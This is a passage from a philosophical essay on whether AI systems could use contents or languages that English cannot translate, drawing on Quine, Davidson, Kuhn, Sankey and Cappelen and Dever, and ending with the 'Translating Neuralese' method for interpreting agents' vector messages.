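A superficialist, in Eklund's terminology, counts strings as representations if they match up with sets of possible worlds, and as alien if they look different enough from ours. Rayo's language meets both of these minimal standards, but so does the language in which "Socrates Plato" means that Socrates taught Plato.

A metaphysics-first approach starts from a theory of propositions, the things that sentences express. On a theory that goes back to Bertrand Russell, the simplest propositions consist of one or more objects and a property or relation, such as the object Socrates and the property wisdom. If every simple proposition is like that, there are no alien propositions for a language to express. Rayo's strings would then either express ordinary propositions or fail to represent anything.

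A cognition-first approach asks how a thinker would use the language. The language would be alien if a thinker could think directly in the form "*ab*", but it would differ from familiar languages only on the surface if anyone who read the sentence "*ab*" had to convert it into a thought of the form "*a* stands in relation R to *b*". The approach can also exclude some languages. For example, a higher being might seem to have a language with one sentence for every set of possible worlds and no structure in any sentence. If there is no good answer to what makes a given sentence stand for one set rather than another, a cognition-first theorist can deny that the being has a language. Eklund presents this as speculation and is unsure how attractive the approach is.

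In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) defends a cognitive account for a different reason. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something that fits none of our parts of speech. We could stipulate that "F" refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund answers that we could then describe what the angels represent but could not present it as they do. Similarly, if we let the letter "A" mean that Socrates is wise, "A" doesn't display a person having a quality, as the sentence "Socrates is wise" does. Richardson replies that we could also stipulate that "F" preserves the relevant features of the logical form of "flurg". Richardson concedes that this may be impossible in practice, but nothing seems to rule it out in principle. We would still be unable to entertain the angels' thought on hearing the word. Richardson therefore calls a language alien if understanding it directly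 takes mental resources that understanding human languages does not.

Richardson's second stipulation is doubtful because it is meant to copy a form that the speaker cannot specify. Even if it works, nobody learns what flurg is by coining "F". The cognition-first approach has an advantage for interpreting AI, because researchers can study how a system processes its sentences, whereas they can settle little from how the sentences look.

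### Would an AI develop such a language?

Eklund draws on work by the philosopher Gabe Dupre to make the case that an AI's English sentences might lack the structure of ours. Dupre defends the Chomskyan view that people acquire language with the help of inborn structures specific to language. Deep-learning systems use general learning methods and are built to reproduce what people say and write, so Dupre concludes that they are unlikely to process language as people do. If he is right, an AI's sentences might perhaps have only the kind of structure that coordinates or Rayo's strings have. They would then be the reverse of "mortal senile wise", because they would look familiar but have an alien structure.

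Eklund also gives several reasons to doubt this. Chomsky's assumptions are controversial, and inferring different content from different processing seems to require the cognition-first approach. AI writing does have grammatical structure, since some strings are well formed and others are not, and differences between kinds of expression can explain why. Nothing prevents a general learner from acquiring English with exactly the structure it has. Eklund allows that the most reasonable view may be that an AI's English sentences mean the same as ours.

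The case is stronger for a language that an AI develops on its own. If its processing differs from ours in the way Dupre describes, we have no reason to assume that its language would be structured like a human one, but that alone is not a reason to expect an alien structure. Eklund's belief that alien languages are possible rests on asking "why not?" and rejecting the arguments against them, including those that others draw from Donald Davidson's attack on the idea of untranslatable conceptual schemes. This gives little indication of how likely any particular system is to develop one. The agents that Gazzaev and colleagues trained to exchange vectors developed their own code, but they had no use in their task for anything that English could not express.

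## Is a meaning that nobody can translate possible at all?

Eklund's question "why not?" is a good reason to believe in alien languages only if nobody has a convincing answer to it. The best-known answer is Davidson's, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He built on the work of W. V. Quine, who had reached a very different conclusion about translation.

### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist who visits people whose language no outsider has studied. With no interpreter, dictionary or related language, the linguist can only watch what the speakers do and what happens around them. Quine called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess.

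To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether people agree. This requires working out which of their replies, say "evet" and "yok", means "yes". To do that, the linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them and see which reply is more common, since people usually agree with what they have just said.

With enough patience, the linguist can establish that people assent to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?". But this doesn't settle what "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a rabbit stage (a brief stretch of a rabbit's life), and pointing at one means pointing at the others too. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle it either, because the linguist first has to decide which local phrase means "is the same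 as". If the phrase instead means "is a stage of the same animal as", the same replies would show that gavagais are rabbit stages.

Quine concluded that linguists could write translation manuals that all fit everything a language's speakers say or would say, but that give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. In his view, there is no fact about which manual is right, except about how to translate sentences closely tied to what people are observing and a few logical words such as "and" and "not".

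So Quine's linguist has too many translations. Each manual gives an English sentence for every sentence of the other language, though some of the matches may be strained. Quine asked how one would translate "Neutrinos lack mass" into the language of people without physics. The translator would have to invent words or use existing ones in new ways, and might explain that these people lack the concepts. Quine accepted that explanation but rejected the idea it suggests, that the sentence has a meaning that exists apart from any language and can be expressed in English but not in theirs.

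Quine's view is awkward for people who believe in untranslatable content as well as for translators. If no fact settles which English sentence means the same as a foreign theoretical sentence, then no fact settles that there is no such English sentence. Anyone who says that an abstract output has a definite content that no English sentence shares is relying on facts about content that Quine denied exist.

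### Working out belief and meaning together

Davidson's interpreter starts with the same kind of evidence but wants to know what a speaker believes as well as what the speaker's words mean. Davidson's example uses ketches and yawls, two-masted sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Your companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they more likely use the word "yawl" differently from you.

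Which sentences a person holds true depends on both what the person believes and what the sentences mean. We could infer either one from the other, but in radical interpretation the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is mostly right, judged by what the interpreter takes to be true. If someone accepts a sentence only when it is raining, the interpreter first guesses that the sentence means that it is raining. The interpreter can later allow for errors that are easy to explain, such as those people make in poor light.

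Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thought interpreters must make it to begin interpreting at all, not that they should make it out of generosity. Quine had made a similar point about logic. If a translator reports that some people accept sentences of the form "p and not p", it is more likely that the translation is bad than that those people believe contradictions.

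### The argument of 1974

Davidson argued against the idea that people could have different conceptual schemes, systems of categories so unlike each other that one group's beliefs have no counterparts in the other's. He noticed that supporters of this idea explain their examples in a single language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", but used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described old scientific theories in modern terms, though he later replied that this is not the same as translating them.

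Davidson first considers total failure, in which we cannot translate any significant range of another language's sentences. His argument has six steps.

1. People whose languages translate into each other share a conceptual scheme, so a completely different scheme would require a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To make sense of such a language, we need some way to tell that it is a language without translating it. The usual suggestion is that a language organises the world or our experience, or else fits it.
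3. Only something with parts can be organised. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but it makes no sense to organise the closet and not the things. A language that organised mountains, or experiences like losing a button, would have to pick out much the same things as ours, and we could translate a good deal of it.
4. For a theory to fit the world, or all possible evidence, is simply for it to be true. The test for a completely different scheme therefore becomes whether it is "largely true but not translatable".
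5. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.
6. We therefore cannot make sense of a language that passes the test.

The fifth step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's Convention T. Under this convention, a satisfactory theory of truth for German must imply a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" for each German sentence. The words after "if and only if" are an English translation of the sentence in quotation marks. Davidson thinks this convention expresses our best intuition about truth, and it makes essential use of translation.

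Davidson then turns to partial failure, in which we can translate some of a language but not all of it. The part we can translate lets us describe the differences, but an interpreter applying charity always has a choice. Suppose the speakers reject a sentence whose natural translation is something we firmly believe. We can say that they have different concepts, or that they have the same concepts and disagree with us, and Davidson holds that no principle or evidence can force us to choose one. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares a single scheme, because if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes are different, we cannot intelligibly say that they are the same.

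### Impossible, or only unrecognisable?

These conclusions concern what we could judge or make sense of, and they don't by themselves show that untranslatable languages cannot exist. In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, McGinn argues that there may be many incommensurable schemes but that we cannot form the concept of one.

The fifth step of Davidson's argument is too weak to support the stronger conclusion. Convention T is a test for theories of truth that we state in a language we know. If English cannot translate some language, then nobody can write a satisfactory theory of truth for that language in English, but it doesn't follow that none of its sentences are true. We can also understand the claim that a sealed letter contains only truths without knowing what the letter says. A defender of Davidson could answer that we are assuming somebody could translate the letter for us. But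 the dispute is about whether the idea of truth requires that assumption.

Thomas Nagel thought that views like Davidson's made reality depend on what human minds can conceive. As Edward explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), Nagel's reply begins with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and can never grasp some truths that other adults can. Beings might exist whose minds surpass ours to the same degree, so there may be truths that require concepts we could never acquire. We can think about such truths in general terms, as things that are the case, without being able to state any of them.

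Edward objects that Nagel explains why Davidson's view is hard to believe but never addresses the argument from Tarski. Edward also offers Davidson a defence. Suppose a child who knows how to play chess learns that one player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child can't follow the explanation, even with demonstrations on the board, although it uses only concepts the child has, such as "king" and "move". So a person can fail to understand a truth that their own language can express. Davidson could therefore accept that superior beings know things we will never understand, and still hold that whatever they say can be translated into English. Richardson takes a similar position in *How to Speak an Alien Language*.

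The chess example answers the charge that Davidson limits reality to what we can grasp, but it doesn't address concepts we lack. Some truths that escape Nagel's nine-year-olds involve mathematical concepts they cannot learn. If the children lived by themselves and one of them argued that their language could express every truth, the conclusion would be false. But they could still translate most of what a visiting mathematician said about food, dogs and the weather. Nagel's comparison therefore supports the possibility of a language that we could translate only in part, but it gives no example of one that we couldn't translate at all.

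Davidson grants that one language may have simple predicates for which another language has no predicate, simple or complex, that applies to exactly the same things. He says these failures of translation are clear when they are "local enough" and we can translate most of what surrounds them. Nagel and Edward both take Davidson to hold that our language can express any truth that another language can, which is hard to reconcile with this passage.

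In a book published in 2005, Davidson wrote that if we do not understand predication, we do not understand how any sentence works. Eklund objects that Davidson seems to generalise only from familiar languages, and denies that Davidson's 1974 argument supports the claim. Eklund is right, because the 1974 argument mainly concerns whether we can translate sentences, not how they must be built. An interpreter could work out the truth conditions of "0111" in the toy weather code without finding a predicate in the string. So even if Davidson is right that we can translate most of any language we could recognise, such a language could still have an alien structure.

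### Interpreting a machine

Cappelen and Dever deny that an interpreter who follows Quine's and Davidson's methods must produce a translation. In one case, the interpreter might recognise an activity, such as sorting objects into categories, as intelligent and guided by beliefs and desires, but find that none of our categories sorts the objects in the same way. This shows that a predicate could lack an English equivalent. But it is another local failure, because to see the activity as sorting we have to identify the objects and notice how they are grouped.

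Cappelen and Dever consider the other case more important. In it, the interpreter cannot begin. Depending on the version, the method requires a speaker who has beliefs and desires, acts rationally or has knowledge. They expect that familiar kinds of AI systems have nothing like desires, and have states that are like beliefs only by analogy. SmartCredit presumably doesn't hold it true that Lucie is high risk in the way her bank manager might. The point is weaker for a system that pursues a goal through many steps, because an interpreter can try to make sense of its choices.

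This reply shows that Davidson's method could miss some contents, if a system without beliefs can have contents at all. Davidson would deny that it can, because he thinks speech requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. On his view, a system with none would have no language for us to fail to translate. Defending alien content in such a system requires a theory of meaning that does not depend on beliefs, such as the theory based on function. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that something like radical translation may still be possible for AI, because people build these systems to satisfy human desires. An interpreter could rely on the desires of the people the system serves.

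Davidson's defenders can best respond by asking what reason anyone could have to think that a system's output expresses a content if nobody can interpret any part of it. Davidson mentions a very short argument that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity would also be evidence that the activity is not speech. He believes the conclusion, but thinks that merely asserting it would make translatability into a familiar language part of the definition of a language.

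An output's effects on other systems are not sufficient evidence of meaning, as the case of the owl-loving models showed. Testimony doesn't help much either. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that Saturnians can translate both. To know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian, we would have to understand what the Saturnian told us, which would be strange enough to make us wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly. We would have the same doubt about an AI system's report that another system's messages are meaningful.

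Gazzaev and colleagues had better evidence that their agents' vectors had content. But they had it only because they could say in English which table entry they had altered, so their evidence was already a partial interpretation.

If two machines exchanged strings that nobody could read and then built a bridge together, we would have good reason to think that the strings carried plans or instructions. But because we would know that the machines were building a bridge, we could also start matching strings with girders and bolts. The facts that make it reasonable to see content in the strings also give an interpreter somewhere to start. So it is hard to see how anyone could justify saying that a particular system has a wholly untranslatable language, though this doesn't prove that such a language is impossible.

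### Gaps in a shared language

Local failures are easier to identify. Quine mentions islanders who, according to an anthropologist, speak of pelicans as their half-brothers. They have a short sentence they assent to when they see either a half-brother or a pelican, and presumably no equally short one for half-brothers alone. English has a short sentence for half-brothers alone, but no equally short one for the combined category. A linguist can establish this difference from what the islanders assent to, without the disputable guesses that led to rabbit stages. English can still express the islanders' category with "or", but it can't express the lifespan system's category that way.

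Even so, the doctors and the lifespan system have much in common. The doctors can identify the patients, the birds and the high-pressure system, and they know what dying young is. Davidson would point out that they could still treat the difference as one of opinion, by saying that the lifespan system's category is simply "disease" and that it wrongly classifies a high-pressure system as diseased.

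The principle of charity counts against that interpretation, at least if we treat the system's flags as something like sentences it holds true. Suppose the flags reliably predict where people will die young. If the system's category is "disease", it is badly wrong about the weather, which makes its excellent predictions hard to explain. If it has a category that we lack, it is mostly right. Davidson used charity to argue that we could never find radically different concepts, but here charity gives the doctors a reason to credit the system with a concept that English cannot express.

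## How does describing what a speaker means differ from translating it?

Doctors who credit the lifespan system with a concept that English lacks still have to find out what the concept is. Thomas Kuhn thought historians of science regularly face a similar task. Kuhn (1982), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, argues that a historian can and must interpret an old theory in a later language, but that translating the theory into that language is neither possible nor necessary.

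Kuhn got the idea from reading Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he was a graduate student in physics in the 1940s when he came across passages in Aristotle that looked like nonsense. They made sense once he stopped giving the words their modern meanings. For example, the Greek word that translators translate as "motion" also covers growth, decay and other kinds of change.

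Melogno (2020), in *Interpretación, traducción y comunicación, variedades de la inconmensurabilidad*, explains that for Kuhn a translator already knows two languages and looks for expressions in one that match expressions in the other, while an interpreter starts with only one language. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, therefore regards Quine's linguist as a language learner. A linguist who succeeds becomes bilingual, but may not be able to translate everything they understand. Kuhn uses "translation" to mean an almost mechanical process in which a manual specifies which string of words can replace which, in a given context, without changing a truth into a falsehood. A bilingual person who has no such replacement for a foreign word can still explain it at length.

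### Explaining phlogiston

One of Kuhn's examples is the chemistry of phlogiston, which the philosopher Howard Sankey describes in *Translation Failure Between Theories*. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that bodies contained "principles", basic constituents that gave them their properties. In their theory, phlogiston was the principle that made things burn. Burning wood released it into the air, and because air could absorb only so much, a fire in a closed vessel soon went out. A heated metal also lost its phlogiston and broke down into a substance called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which contained phlogiston, turned it back into metal.

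Anyone who follows this explanation has a fair idea of what "phlogiston" meant, but the explanation gives a modern chemist no word or phrase to use instead. In Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory, burning things take in oxygen from the air. Lavoisier did think that a heat substance, caloric, escapes during burning, but "caloric" doesn't translate "phlogiston" because he thought caloric came from the oxygen gas and not from the wood. The phlogiston chemists also held that burning simply was the release of phlogiston, and no substance in Lavoisier's theory fits that description.

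"Dephlogisticated air" looks easier to translate. Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and obtained a gas in which things burned unusually well. He reasoned that it was air without phlogiston, and so had room for the phlogiston that a fire gives off. Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed translating Priestley's phrase as "oxygen" where Priestley was referring to the gas in a vessel, and as "the air from which phlogiston has been removed" where he was relying on the theory.

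Sankey objects that this treats the phrase "dephlogisticated air" as if it were ambiguous. Translating "bank" into French as *rive* for the side of a river and *banque* for a financial institution loses nothing, because the two meanings are unconnected. But Priestley used his phrase in a single sense. He thought the gas in the vessel was the substance the theory described. Translating his remark that a vessel contains dephlogisticated air as the true remark that it contains oxygen loses his mistaken idea of what the gas was.

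Sankey's argument relies on a strict standard, under which a translation must pick out its subject in the same way as the original. A faithful paraphrase must meet a similar standard, since "creature with a heart" does not mean "creature with kidneys", even if they apply to the same animals. But "oxygen" is good enough for someone who only wants to know which gas Priestley had collected.

*A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (Kindi, 2017) reports that Kuhn found some statements of the phlogiston theory easy to put into modern terms. He found others difficult because "principle" had lost its chemical meaning and "element" had acquired new functions. Chemists defined the small group of difficult words in terms of one another, so replacing them one at a time breaks the connections between them. This is the kind of local translation failure that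 Davidson accepted.

### Understanding without translating

*Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* (Sankey, 1991) gives a general reason why people can understand a language they can't translate. Translation is a relation between two languages and requires one to be able to express what the other expresses, while understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Children learn their first language without another to translate it into, and bilingual people can follow a conversation in either language without converting it into the other.

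People who are fluent in French and English can understand a French sentence without translating it, but they can usually supply an English version if asked. Their fluency therefore doesn't show that someone can understand something their other language cannot express. The word "phlogiston" is better evidence of that, because historians understand it and still can't find a substitute in modern chemistry.

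We can describe a notion without having a word that expresses it. Hilary Putnam disagreed, calling it "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo's notions were incommensurable with ours and then to describe them at length. But Sankey points out in another paper that one can say in a third language that two languages fail to translate into each other, without expressing the content that one of them lacks. For instance, one can say in ordinary English that Priestley had a term for a substance whose release is burning and that Lavoisier had no such term.

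Peter Achinstein raised the more practical objection that teachers explain new theories using words students already know. If nobody could translate a new theory into familiar terms, it seems that students would have to learn it as small children learn their first words, by watching scientists in the laboratory and noticing what they apply their terms to. Sankey replies that the vocabularies of the old and new theories are small parts of a shared natural language, so a teacher can use the rest of that language to help students learn the new words directly.

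Kuhn's account of how students learn Newtonian mechanics shows how a teacher can use familiar words to explain a term that can't be translated into them. Students need words for objects, places and speeds before they start, but definitions play almost no part in learning "force". The teacher presents examples of forces, such as a stretched spring or a person's muscular effort, and contrasts them with motion that needs no force. Kuhn remembered a lecturer illustrating this by sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass. Students learn "mass" together with the law that force equals mass times acceleration, so they acquire the word and a belief about the world at once, even though no combination of the words they already knew means the same as "mass".

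A different objection relies on the principle of effability, which holds that anything a person can think can be said in any natural language. If an English speaker can understand a foreign sentence, they can think the thought it expresses, so it must be possible to express that thought in English. Sankey thinks the principle is plausible only if languages can grow without limit. Anything that can be said in another language can then be said in English, because English speakers can always add the vocabulary. But this makes the principle trivial, and it doesn't imply that the phlogiston theorist's terms have equivalents in the vocabulary of the oxygen theory.

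English now includes the word "phlogiston", but Kuhn thinks such words have to be kept apart from the rest of the vocabulary and reserved for special purposes, because they presuppose beliefs that the rest of the vocabulary contradicts. A chemist can use "phlogiston" to explain what Priestley thought, but not to report what happened in the laboratory this morning.

This affects what it means to call an AI's content alien. A single missing term is enough if "alien" means that English cannot express the content now. But if it means that English could never express it, Sankey's concession implies that English speakers would have to be unable to ever learn a word for it, which would be a limit of their minds rather than their vocabulary.

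Another objection is that interpreting is translating if interpreters apply charity by matching a speaker's remarks with true sentences of their own. Sankey answers that interpreters can assume speakers are mostly right without restating what they say. He also thinks this assumption is a poor guide to scientific theories, most of which have turned out to be false. He recommends instead assuming that scientists are rational given their evidence and their time. Priestley's reasoning about the new gas was rational in this sense, although his conclusion was wrong. Rationality is harder to assume of the lifespan system, which may have nothing like reasons.

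Kindi questions Kuhn by arguing that translation remains possible even when two languages share no meanings. On this view, a concept is an open-ended series of uses, and translating a word means finding a way to extend those uses into another language. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared translation to replacing a joke with a joke in another language, which people can often do although there is no general method. But the new joke may make an audience laugh without meaning the same thing as the original, so a translator can succeed in Kindi's sense even when no faithful paraphrase exists.

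### Translating without understanding

A person can also translate perfectly between two languages without understanding either, as Davidson pointed out in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Suppose someone who knows only English has a manual that matches every Finnish sentence with a Turkish one, such as "Lumi on valkoista" with "Kar beyazdır". They could translate a whole Finnish novel into Turkish without learning that either of these sentences is about snow. They would learn more from a Finnish-English manual, but only because they already understand English.

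David Lewis made a similar complaint in *General Semantics* (1970) about the work of the linguists Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal. They represented the meanings of English sentences with combinations of symbols called semantic markers. Lewis replied that the markers amounted to another language, which he named Markerese. A person could know how to translate an English sentence into Markerese without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true. Similarly, a program could convert one model's vectors into another's perfectly without showing what either model represents.

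### The missing sentence

A theory of truth of the kind Davidson wanted does more than a translation manual. It produces statements of the form "S is true if and only if p", where S names a foreign sentence and p is a sentence of the interpreter's own language. For example, "'Lumi on valkoista' is true if and only if snow is white" refers to the Finnish sentence and uses an English one to say something about snow.

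For content that English lacks, no English sentence is a suitable replacement for p in "S is true if and only if p". A suitable replacement has to do more than make the whole statement true. "'Lumi on valkoista' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, since snow is white and grass is green, but it badly misrepresents the Finnish sentence. Writing "S is true if and only if things are as S says they are" doesn't help either, because the same can be written for every sentence in every language, and nobody learns anything from it.

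Suppose an interpreter could say exactly when S would be true, in the form "S is true if and only if p". If they also knew that S is true, they could infer p, an English sentence that is true in exactly the same circumstances as S. So if English cannot specify the circumstances in which an output would be true, an interpreter cannot get around the problem by talking about the output instead of the world. Description has an advantage over paraphrase when English can specify the circumstances but would express them differently, when the output has no truth conditions, or when a partial account is enough.

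Sets of possible worlds are useful when the difficulty lies in a sentence's structure, as with "0111" in the toy weather code. But the interpreter still has to specify the set. If they can only describe it as "the worlds in which these patients have the feature that the lifespan system has found", they haven't supplied the missing category.

Outputs that constrain probabilities avoid the difficulty with p, since nobody needs to say when they are true. If an output requires rain to be at least twice as probable as snow, an interpreter can describe it by saying which opinions satisfy it. A forecaster who gives rain a 40% chance and snow 15% satisfies it, but one who gives them 30% and 20% doesn't. An English instruction such as "Treat rain as at least twice as likely as snow" may even impose the same constraint.

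An interpreter can also describe a state by its functional role, that is, by its causes and effects. For example, an interpreter might find that the lifespan system's flag responds to certain weather records and hospital admissions, and that the system raises its forecast of deaths whenever the flag goes up. This description doesn't require an English word for the category, but it explains what the flag does inside the system and may leave open what the flag indicates about a patient.

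*How to Speak an Alien Language* distinguishes two kinds of understanding that fit this contrast. A person understands an utterance directly if they entertain its content when they hear it, and indirectly if they know or believe that it means such and such. The doctors could understand the flag indirectly if they knew it means that a patient has the feature with this role. But hearing the alarm still wouldn't make them think what the system represents, the way hearing "snow" makes an English speaker think of snow.

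### Six combinations out of sixteen

Suppose a device checks whether seeds are round, dark, smooth and heavy, and its job is to signal six of the sixteen possible combinations by raising a flag. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, in that order, the six are 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. A raised flag is correct if the seed has one of these combinations and mistaken if it doesn't, for example because a stuck sensor has reported a light seed as heavy.

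An onlooker who has never seen the list can refer to the flag's content by saying "This seed is the way the flag indicates". The remark is true whenever the flag is correct. But the onlooker could say the same about any signal, and would not know what to look for in the seed.

Someone with the list can say from outside that the flag is correct when the seed has one of the six combinations. They can also examine the seed themselves and discover the stuck sensor. But their statement is about the flag and doesn't commit them to any claim about the seed in front of them. Someone who notices that every combination on the list contains exactly two 1s can instead say of the seed, "This seed has exactly two of the four features."

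The flag may mean "This seed has exactly two of the features", but the person with the list could equally have said "This seed has one of these six combinations" or "This seed has as many of the features as it lacks". All three sentences are about the seed, and with four features they are true of the same seeds. They would be true of different seeds if the manufacturer built a version with six features. Of the 64 possible combinations in that version, 15 have exactly two features present, 20 have three present and three absent, and none are on the original list of six.

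The list therefore determines when the flag is correct, but not which of the three sentences, if any, is a faithful paraphrase. An engineer might be able to say more about how the device works. It may count the features and compare the total with two, or it may compare the number of features present with the number absent. It may also store the six combinations and look each seed up. In that case, the clumsy sentence about six combinations would be the best paraphrase, because "exactly two" would wrongly imply that the device generalises.

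### When a formula replaces the list

If the device used 10,000 yes-or-no features, the number of possible combinations would have more than 3,000 digits, so nobody could list them. But the rule might still fit in a booklet. It could assign each feature a weight, add up the weights of the features a seed has, and count the flag as correct if the total is above 50.

The mathematical notation doesn't by itself prevent this rule from being a paraphrase. A person can read it aloud in English, assert it of a particular seed, and draw conclusions from it. Some everyday statements also express calculations. For example, saying that a patient's body mass index is above 30 means that their weight in kilograms, divided by the square of their height in metres, is above 30. Here the formula is a faithful paraphrase, and the statement has no deeper meaning.

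The seed example leaves more room for doubt. Doubling all the weights and raising the threshold from 50 to 100 gives a different formula that is correct about exactly the same seeds. *How to Speak an Alien Language* discusses a comparable pair, "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero". The same facts plausibly make both true, but only the second seems to treat numbers as objects. If a sentence's structure is part of its content, a formula could be right about every case and still differ in content from the device's output. An interpreter would then have to find out which formula, if any, resembles what the device does.

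A formula can also describe the wrong thing. SmartCredit's 150,000 connections amount to an enormous formula for its scores, which anyone with access to the program could write down and use to predict every verdict. But if "high risk" on the screen means high risk, the formula isn't even an approximate paraphrase, because a perfectly safe borrower could satisfy it. If the formula were the output's meaning, every verdict would be correct by definition, and SmartCredit could err only through a hardware fault. The seed device avoids this problem only because the example stipulates what its flag is for. An interpreter who knows all of a real system's internal numbers can predict its outputs, but needs a theory of what gives them their meaning to identify which are mistakes.

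Still, a formula can be far more useful than a list. If the lifespan system's category turned out to be a formula, doctors could apply it to new patients and work out which changes in a patient's circumstances would move them out of danger. They might do this without seeing what the patients have in common with the birds.

| Description | Identify the content | Predict the output | Check whether the output is true | Reason with the content | Assert the content |
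|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing ("whatever the flag means") | Yes | No | No | Hardly at all | Only by endorsing the flag |
| Functional role | Yes, if nothing else has the same role | Yes | Only if the role determines what counts as a mistake | In part | No |
| Truth conditions, as a list or formula | Up to differences that never affect truth | Yes, if the system is accurate | Yes, if one can find out the relevant facts | Yes, by looking up or calculating | Perhaps; one can at least assert something true in the same circumstances |
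| Faithful paraphrase | Yes | Yes, if the system is accurate | Yes, if one can find out the relevant facts | Yes | Yes |

A faithful paraphrase does best on most of these tasks, but not on prediction. Suppose a bank customer knows that "high risk" on SmartCredit's screen means high risk. The customer will expect a reckless bitcoin speculator to get a bad score, and may be wrong, because the program is bad at judging bitcoin speculators. An engineer who has studied how the score responds to different applications can predict the program's mistake without any view about what the words mean.

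## How close can an imperfect paraphrase come?

An interpreter who cannot find an English sentence with the same content as an output can look for one whose content corresponds to the output's. Cappelen and Dever call this bridging. For instance, doctors might treat the lifespan system's category as roughly "weakened by infection" and see how useful that paraphrase is.

Metaphysicians use a similar method. A philosopher who believes that only tiny indivisible things exist may replace "There is a chair" with "Some tiny things are arranged chairwise". But that philosopher understands the original sentence, thinks it false, and wants a true sentence that people could assert in the same circumstances. The doctors don't have the original content, and the system may not assert anything, so the doctors have to decide for themselves what makes a substitute good enough.

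### Similar contents and shared parts

The simplest link between an output and an imperfect paraphrase is similarity of meaning. Gottlob Frege held that a name has a sense, a way of presenting the thing it refers to, and that two people rarely attach the same sense to a name. One person may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and another as Alexander's teacher. They can still talk about him if their senses are similar enough, and perhaps it is enough that both refer to the same man.

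Two contents can also share a part. A description of a painting conveys some of what the painting depicts and leaves out what only a picture can convey. An alien content might consist of something that can be said in English plus something that can't. Or the system's content might be coarser than ours. If a system had a single state for what English divides into drizzle, rain and sleet, an interpreter could match it with the whole group of words or pick one, such as "rain", which would add detail that the system does not represent.

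### Mapping one kind of content onto another

Some contents differ too much in kind for either bridge to work. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an interpreter could then look for a rule that pairs each content of one kind with a content of the other. For examples, they take rival philosophical theories of human language and imagine a community that fits each one.

In an expressivist community, the rule pairs each expression of a state of mind with the corresponding report, so "ouch" becomes "I am in pain". A nurse learns much the same from either. But someone faking pain to get out of work says something false with "I am in pain", whereas their "ouch" is only insincere. The losses are greater for moral language. If "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval, the rule turns it into "I disapprove of murder". When Alice says that murder is wrong and Bob says that it isn't, they disagree. The rule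 replaces this disagreement with Alice's report that she disapproves of murder and Bob's report that he doesn't, which can both be true.

The other example is David Lewis's theory that the content of a belief is a property that believers ascribe to themselves. When Alex thinks "I am hungry", the content is the property of being hungry. A property is not true or false, but Alex can be right or wrong to ascribe it to himself, so someone who believes in propositions can map Alex's thought to the proposition that Alex is hungry.

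This mapping loses what Alex has in common with Bea when she thinks "I am hungry" too. On Lewis's theory their thoughts have the same content, but the mapping gives one proposition about Alex and another about Bea. It also loses part of the connection between thought and action. If Alex has amnesia and reads in a hospital file that Alex is allergic to penicillin, he may still accept the drug, because he doesn't know that he is Alex. Cappelen and Dever also give an opposite rule, which maps a proposition to the property of living in a world where it is true. Applying both rules to Alex's thought gives the property of living in a world where Alex is hungry, which differs from the original content because Bea has this property even when she is not hungry.

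Cappelen and Dever accept that mapping alien contents to ours may not allow communication in the strict sense, and they call what it does allow "communication*". To find a good mapping, they return to the question of what contents are for and look for a content of ours that serves the same purpose as the alien one.

### Matching a listener's beliefs

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) found a way to measure how well a translation does one such job, informing a listener. They trained pairs of neural-network agents to play cooperative games. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other exchange vectors of 64 numbers as they try to reach their destinations without colliding. The researchers called this sort of code "neuralese".

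Nobody is bilingual in neuralese and English. Pairing each neuralese vector with whatever people say in the same situation is unreliable, since an agent might report its position where a person would announce a plan. Andreas and colleagues instead use a four-step method that treats two messages as translations to the degree that they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

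1. Estimate how likely a speaker is to send each message in each situation, using the agents' behaviour for vectors and transcripts of human games for English.
2. Use Bayes's rule to work out how probable each situation is for a listener who receives the message and knows their own surroundings.
3. Calculate how far the beliefs produced by a vector diverge from those produced by an English phrase.
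4. Average the result over the contexts in which the messages are likely to occur, and choose the phrase with the lowest average.

The third step uses a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p*(*x*) × log₂ [*p*(*x*) ÷ *t*(*x*)]

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* after the original message, *t*(*x*) is its probability after the translation, and the sum is over all situations. With base-2 logarithms, D is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. D is zero when the two messages produce identical beliefs.

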